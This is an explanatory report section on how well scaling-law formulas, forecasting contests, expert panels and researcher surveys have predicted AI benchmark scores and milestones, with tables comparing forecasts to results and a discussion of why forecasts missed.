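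Averaging across tasks makes forecasts more accurate because errors partly cancel. If a forecast typically misses each of 25 tasks by 15 points, and the misses are independent, it will typically miss their average by only 3 points. The benefit is smaller if something unexpected, such as a new training method, affects many tasks at once.

Many individual tasks don't follow a simple trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how scores change as the loss falls. Only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a trend, or had no trend.

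The 39 percent depends partly on what counts as predictable. Lourie and colleagues looked for a relationship that becomes a straight line after a simple transformation. They classed a steep S-curve as a failure because it is hard to extend from its flat beginning, although this gets easier once the score starts to rise. They also used results from existing studies, and larger models might give a different share.

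The trend on a task can change with the details of the experiment. In one study, scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell as models improved. In another, which gave models more answer options and differed in other ways, the scores followed a clean curve. One study found a trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the other did not because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

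### Tests on models held back from the fit

A close fit to known scores is weak evidence that a method can forecast. In a back-test, researchers fit the curve to the scores of some models and compare its predictions with the scores of the models they left out.

Some of the best results come from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. These researchers, working at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted scores directly from compute, without the loss as a middle step. Their formula is

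−ln *Q* = *A* / *C*^*α*

Here *Q* is the score as a fraction, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. Suppose *α* is 0.2 and a model scores 62.5 percent on a test with four options per question, so that *Q* is 0.5. Ten times the compute reduces −ln *Q* from 0.69 to 0.44, which raises the score to 73 percent. A hundred times the original compute raises it to 82 percent.

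The researchers fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more. Across twelve benchmarks, the forecasts missed by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The average miss was 0.5 points on SciQ, a science test, and 5.6 on GSM8K.

In a separate comparison, the direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues say the two-step method does worse because an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score. On ARC Challenge, a two-step curve fitted the known models better than one of the direct curves, but predicted the larger models' scores less accurately.

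This was a fairly easy test, however. All the models shared the same basic design, training recipe and mixture of data. If training compute keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, a factor of 6.7 is only about 16 months of growth. The researchers also left out of the fit any model that scored within 5 points of guessing. Their formula therefore describes how a score grows once models have begun to succeed, but it doesn't help predict when an emergent ability will appear.

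Forecasts of programming test results have extrapolated further. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval before it finished training the model, using models trained with up to a thousand times less compute. It also noted that results on individual problems could get worse as models grew, even though the overall trend was smooth.

A later study, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), suggests a shorter limit. It found that forecasts of pass rates were reliable only if the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the compute of the model being forecast. Within that range, the error in −ln(pass rate) levelled off at around 10 percent. If the true pass rate were 50 percent, an error of that size would give a forecast of about 47 or 54 percent.

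Forecasts are less accurate when the models come from many developers. Pimpale and colleagues back-tested six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the best scores in the next. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of the model's quality, such as its Elo rating (based on people's choices between pairs of answers) or the main component of its scores across benchmarks.

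The table gives the typical error in percentage points. It is a root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses.

| Middle step | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Main component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The methods based on release date had the lowest errors, perhaps because the date reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But the differences in error rest on few data points, since only record-setting models counted, and some test periods lasted only two months. An error of 8 points over a few months doesn't show how large the same method's error would be after two years.

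The forecasts for harder tests have very wide ranges. RE-Bench gives AI systems research tasks in machine learning, and a score of 1 equals the expert baseline. The central forecast was that a system would reach that score around December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting benchmark scores reliably as a challenge, despite many attempts with more complicated curves. Forecasts generally work best for the next, somewhat larger model of a familiar kind.

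### What breaks the forecasts

New training methods make a forecast unreliable because they change the relationship that the curve describes. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models that had improved through more pre-training, and warned that reasoning models such as o1 might progress faster. Scaling laws for pre-training are also of little use in predicting how much reinforcement learning will improve a model afterwards.

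Researchers can address part of this problem by including the computing power used at test time in their formulas. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to predict how often a model solves a programming problem at least once in a given number of attempts. For combinations of model size and number of attempts that they had held out, the predictions were off by an average of 2.8 points. However, repeated attempts are a much simpler use of compute than long written reasoning, so the result may not apply to reasoning models.

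Changes in test conditions can affect a score as much as a better model does, so a forecast is ambiguous unless it specifies them. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the programming problems with the simple tools that Pimpale and colleagues gave it. The best public system known to use the same model solved 62 percent. The researchers therefore forecast scores for January 2026 of 54 percent with simple tools and 87 percent with the best available.

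Forecasters must also account for changes to a test. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared the time horizons of seven models on METR's old and new sets of tasks. A doubling on the old set corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.6. A chart that switched from old to new values partway through could therefore show faster growth even if the rate of progress had not changed. Seven models are too few to estimate the relationship precisely, and Costa estimates that about 31 would be needed to reliably detect a 10 percent difference in slope.

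A forecast by date contains a hidden assumption that developers will keep increasing compute at the past rate. If growth slows, a forecast from compute can still be right about what a certain amount of compute will achieve, but wrong about when a developer will use that much. A score that requires 100 times today's compute would take 3.3 years to reach if compute grew 4.1-fold a year, but 6.6 years if it only doubled each year.

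Outsiders often can't forecast from compute because they don't know how much the leading models used. Costa examined 62 selected models, 27 of them closed. Nineteen of the closed models had no available compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. Only seven of the 62 had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. All 35 open models had compute estimates, but none had a time horizon, so forecasters can't simply substitute them for the closed models.

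## Forecasts by experts and forecasters

People who forecast benchmark scores can fit a curve to past results, but they can also allow for recent news, new methods and their own doubts about the curve. Since 2021, several contests and surveys have collected numerical forecasts from them, which can be checked against the actual results.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, offered prizes for forecasts of the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. They assigned probabilities across the possible scores, which showed how sure they were. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares their central forecasts for the first year with the results.

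| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 (%) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU | multiple-choice exams | 57.1 | 68 |
| Something Something v2 | recognising actions in video | 73.0 | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | small pictures altered to mislead a system | 70.4 | somewhat lower |

The record on MATH was 6.9 percent when the contest opened, and the forecasters did not expect it to pass 50 percent until 2025. The record rose nearly four times as much in the first year as they had forecast, measured in log-odds.

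Almost all of that rise came from one system, Google's Minerva, and Google published its score on the last day that counted for the forecast. If Google had published it a day later, the record would still have been about 7 percent, and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been slightly too high.

The forecasters had given very little chance to scores as high as the actual results on MATH and MMLU, partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, guessed that without the limit his 90 percent range would have had a 40 percent chance of including the MMLU result. He thought the MATH result would very probably still have been above his range.

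Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH record for 2026, using software without such a limit. They gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3 percent, which Minerva reached in 2022.

Steinhardt suspects that most AI researchers would have done even worse than the forecasters. In 2021 he was surprised by how much progress the forecasters expected, and at least one person told his group that MATH was pointless because it was far too hard for models. But he had no forecasts from researchers made in advance, so this is mostly a guess.

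### A better second round

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, which were much more accurate. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH record of 69.6 percent was at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU record at the 66th. The 50th percentile was his central forecast. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was slightly more accurate than his.

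Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were far off on MMLU for the second year running, although they had an extra month of information. Their central forecast for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5 percent. Steinhardt pointed out then that combining two existing models would give about 74.2 percent. GPT-4 later scored 86.4 percent.

Two results are too few to show that Steinhardt is a good forecaster, but he had also published his reasoning. For MATH, he listed possible improvements, such as larger models and better prompts, and estimated how many points each might add. He found it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points, and the record rose by about 19. Most of the improvements on his list happened, but he had forgotten that larger models are usually also trained on more data.

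By the second round, everyone also knew that the record had unexpectedly jumped from 7 to 50 percent in 2022. That gave forecasters good reason to widen their ranges, so the second round does not show that they would anticipate the next jump.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts on these risks, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting world events. The two groups tried to persuade each other before giving their final forecasts.

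The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the outcome on four AI questions. QuALITY is a reading-comprehension benchmark with long passages.

| Question | Experts (%) | Superforecasters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| MMLU | 25.0 | 7.2 |
| QuALITY | 43.5 | 20.1 |
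| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Average | 24.6 | 9.7 |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Something with a 9 percent chance should still happen about one time in eleven, so any single row is weak evidence of poor forecasting. Four unlikely outcomes out of four are stronger evidence, though the rows are related, because the same improvements in language models raised the scores on all four.

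Part of the experts' advantage may be that they had heard about Minerva in time, as Steinhardt suggests. Minerva had already scored about 50 percent on MATH when the superforecasters made their first forecasts, yet they gave only a 5 percent chance to a score above 55 percent in 2024. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament.

Over all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much from climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts had also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters, which made their AI forecasts more accurate.

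Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules are hard to beat on those, so this result does not mean that a trend line would have predicted the AI results.

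### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 equals the expert baseline. Scores on the other benchmarks are percentages.

| Benchmark | Task | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
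| RE-Bench | machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software problems | 55.0 | 88 | 80.9 |
| Cybench | hacking competitions | 35 | 62 | 82 |
| OSWorld | using a computer | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 2.0 | 40 | 40.7 |

The forecasters came much closer to the actual results than Hypermind's did in 2022. They were nearly right on two of the five results, underestimated two and overestimated one. In log-odds, the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified was about as large as the underestimate on OSWorld.

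On RE-Bench, the survey respondents were also more accurate than Pimpale and colleagues' formula, which predicted that AI would reach the expert baseline about a year later than the survey's median implied. On SWE-bench Verified, the respondents and the formula were wrong in the same way. The formula predicted a score of 87 percent for January 2026 with the best available tools.

But respondents who answered in January had much less of the year's progress left to predict, because OpenAI had already announced o3. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. During that time, o3 raised the FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent and the SWE-bench Verified score to 71.7 percent.

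The respondents were not typical either. Most had heard of the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their results are therefore not evidence that AI researchers or the public foresaw the scores of 2025.

Some forecasters who shared their reasons on Cybench had expected developers to hide high scores, because hacking skill would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores usually rise quickly to the ceiling once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Their median forecast was 88 percent, higher than the 87 percent of problems that at least one model run by Epoch AI had solved.

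### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now also runs a monthly survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

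The score matched a forecast for five years later, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 problems, a result consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 62 percent. One reader noted that the previous leading models had solved only one problem each, but three different problems between them. The benchmark's problems also change, and scores could fall on a later, harder set. Under FRI's rules, however, the answer for 2026 can no longer fall below 33 percent, even if the score was partly luck.

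In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to predict the longest METR time horizon at an 80 percent success rate by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute's report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months left in the year, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was above the public's forecast and close to the other two.

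The experts also gave 2030 as the median date for an 80 percent horizon of eight hours, and the superforecasters gave 2028. Starting from 3.1 hours in May 2026, the horizon would reach eight hours by about October 2026 if it doubled every four months, or by about February 2027 if it doubled every seven. The experts therefore either expected a marked slowdown or did not make this calculation.

Even people who follow AI closely can underestimate its progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits mid-January predictions about the year's progress. By early March, the forecast for METR's 50 percent time horizon already seemed clearly too low.

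### Forecasts that were too fast

Well-known people have often expected too much of AI. Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (a famous mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize) that year, but none did.

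*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI systems that automate AI research and then improve very quickly. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a later check of its predictions by the same authors, puts the real pace at about 70 to 90 percent of the predicted one. The scenario overestimated the pace of progress, but by much less than Hypermind's forecasters underestimated it on MATH.

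### Were the questions chosen because progress was surprising?

Steinhardt chose his four benchmarks before anyone knew the results, so he did not select them because the results were surprising. Later accounts have been more selective. The misses on MATH and MMLU became famous, but people seldom mention the smaller misses on the two vision benchmarks, one of which was in the opposite direction. On Metaculus's earlier AI questions, forecasters had if anything expected slightly more progress than occurred, though the evidence for that was weak.

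The later contests reused MATH and MMLU, so their results are not independent evidence that people underestimate AI. A single advance in language models could make several groups of forecasters wrong at once.

When models have barely begun to solve a benchmark, a forecast can be too low by much more than it can be too high, because a record cannot fall. When the record on MATH was 6.9 percent and the forecast was 12.7, the forecast could be at most 5.8 points too high but as much as 87 points too low. Contests about such benchmarks will therefore tend to produce large underestimates, even if forecasters have no general bias.

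This objection applies less to the AI Digest's survey, because its organisers chose five benchmarks in advance and all five were later scored. Its results do not show a strong bias in either direction.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. It asks mainly about milestones described in words rather than scores, so many of the answers are hard to check.

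In 2016 the researchers as a group gave a 50% chance that AI would translate languages as well as people by 2024, and a 50% chance that it would write high-school essays by 2026. AI was writing such essays sooner than that, and by 2023 pupils were handing in work written by language models. Whether the translation forecast was right depends on the standard for matching human translators, as the dispute over Microsoft's Chinese–English system showed.

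The 2023 survey included milestones that are easier to test. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports at least a 50 percent chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. The fine-tuning milestone may well have been reached early. RE-Bench includes a task to fine-tune GPT-2, and by the end of 2025 a system had an average score on the benchmark above the expert baseline. But that average covers five tasks, and RE-Bench supplies starting code, so the achievement is not quite the same.

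The wording of a question can shift forecasts by decades. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, co-written by Korzekwa of AI Impacts, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, but they gave the same chance of every occupation becoming fully automatable only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first. It is 69 years later, so the respondents evidently did not base both answers on one consistent forecast.

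The gap remained in the latest survey, which gave 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The two wordings of the question therefore produced dates 56 years apart, while the date for all tasks had moved by only 19 years in the eight years since 2016.

In surveys of AI timelines, each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10 percent chance by one year and 50 percent by another. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). Both steps require judgement, so two analysts could publish different dates from the same answers.

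The answers also don't represent everyone in the field. Only about 10 percent of the researchers invited to the latest survey replied, and Portfolio notes that people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because they publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. However, AI Impacts found that most groups responded to its 2023 survey at similar rates, which somewhat reduces the concern.

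LEAP's members estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. Their average answer was 23 percent, which FRI first reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objected that a predicted share of the panel is different from the probability of the scenario. Someone certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would also be certain that most would not. FRI changed the wording of its report, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

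### Why forecasters were wrong

Early results on MATH misled people about how fast scores would improve. By 2021 researchers had tested only a few models on it, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, and scores were low and rose very slowly with model size. The benchmark's makers thought that progress would need better methods as well as larger models. They were right, but better methods arrived within 18 months. On LAMBADA, an earlier test of predicting a passage's last word, the best score had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year. Forecasters who had looked up cases like that would have had reason to predict a much wider range of scores for MATH.

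Minerva combined several changes that the early results did not include. Google further trained a large model on mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common answer from many attempts. A forecaster in 2021 could hardly have predicted that exact combination, but could have left some probability for methods nobody had tried yet. One of Steinhardt's conclusions from his second round was that forecasters should allow for "other" improvements.

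Forecasters may also have kept their predictions too close to the current record. One participant suggested that Hypermind's website encouraged this by showing the latest score next to the question. Steinhardt adds that most beginners make their ranges too narrow, and even the AI experts in FRI's tournament may have been too confident about how high MATH scores could go.

Some apparent forecasting errors come from unclear rules about which results count. Soon after Steinhardt's second round closed, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3 percent on MATH, almost 15 points above the official record. Readers disagreed about whether that score should count. One said that nothing in Metaculus's question ruled it out, while another cited a clarification from early 2022 and argued that the people tested on MATH had no calculators. A forecast of 80 percent would have looked slightly too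 low if the score counted and much too high if it didn't.

Scoring a result can also be a matter of opinion. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3 percent for OSWorld at the end of 2025 and later changed it to 72.6 percent, which doubled the forecasters' error. The RE-Bench result came only from Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and a stronger, untested model might have scored higher. *Hurtling through 2026* describes a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Its author first counted the prediction as wrong, then decided the case was more ambiguous.

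### Benchmark forecasts and dates for general AI

Accurately forecasting next year's benchmark scores is weak evidence that someone is right about when AI will match people at all work. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected AI to reach that level by 2030 forecast higher scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. FRI likewise found no correlation between accuracy on its tournament's short-run questions and beliefs about the risk of human extinction.

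Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive, if only one of them expects high scores to translate soon into useful work. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey had trouble forecasting that translation even over a single year. They were close on most of the benchmarks, but they forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the companies reached $30.4 billion.
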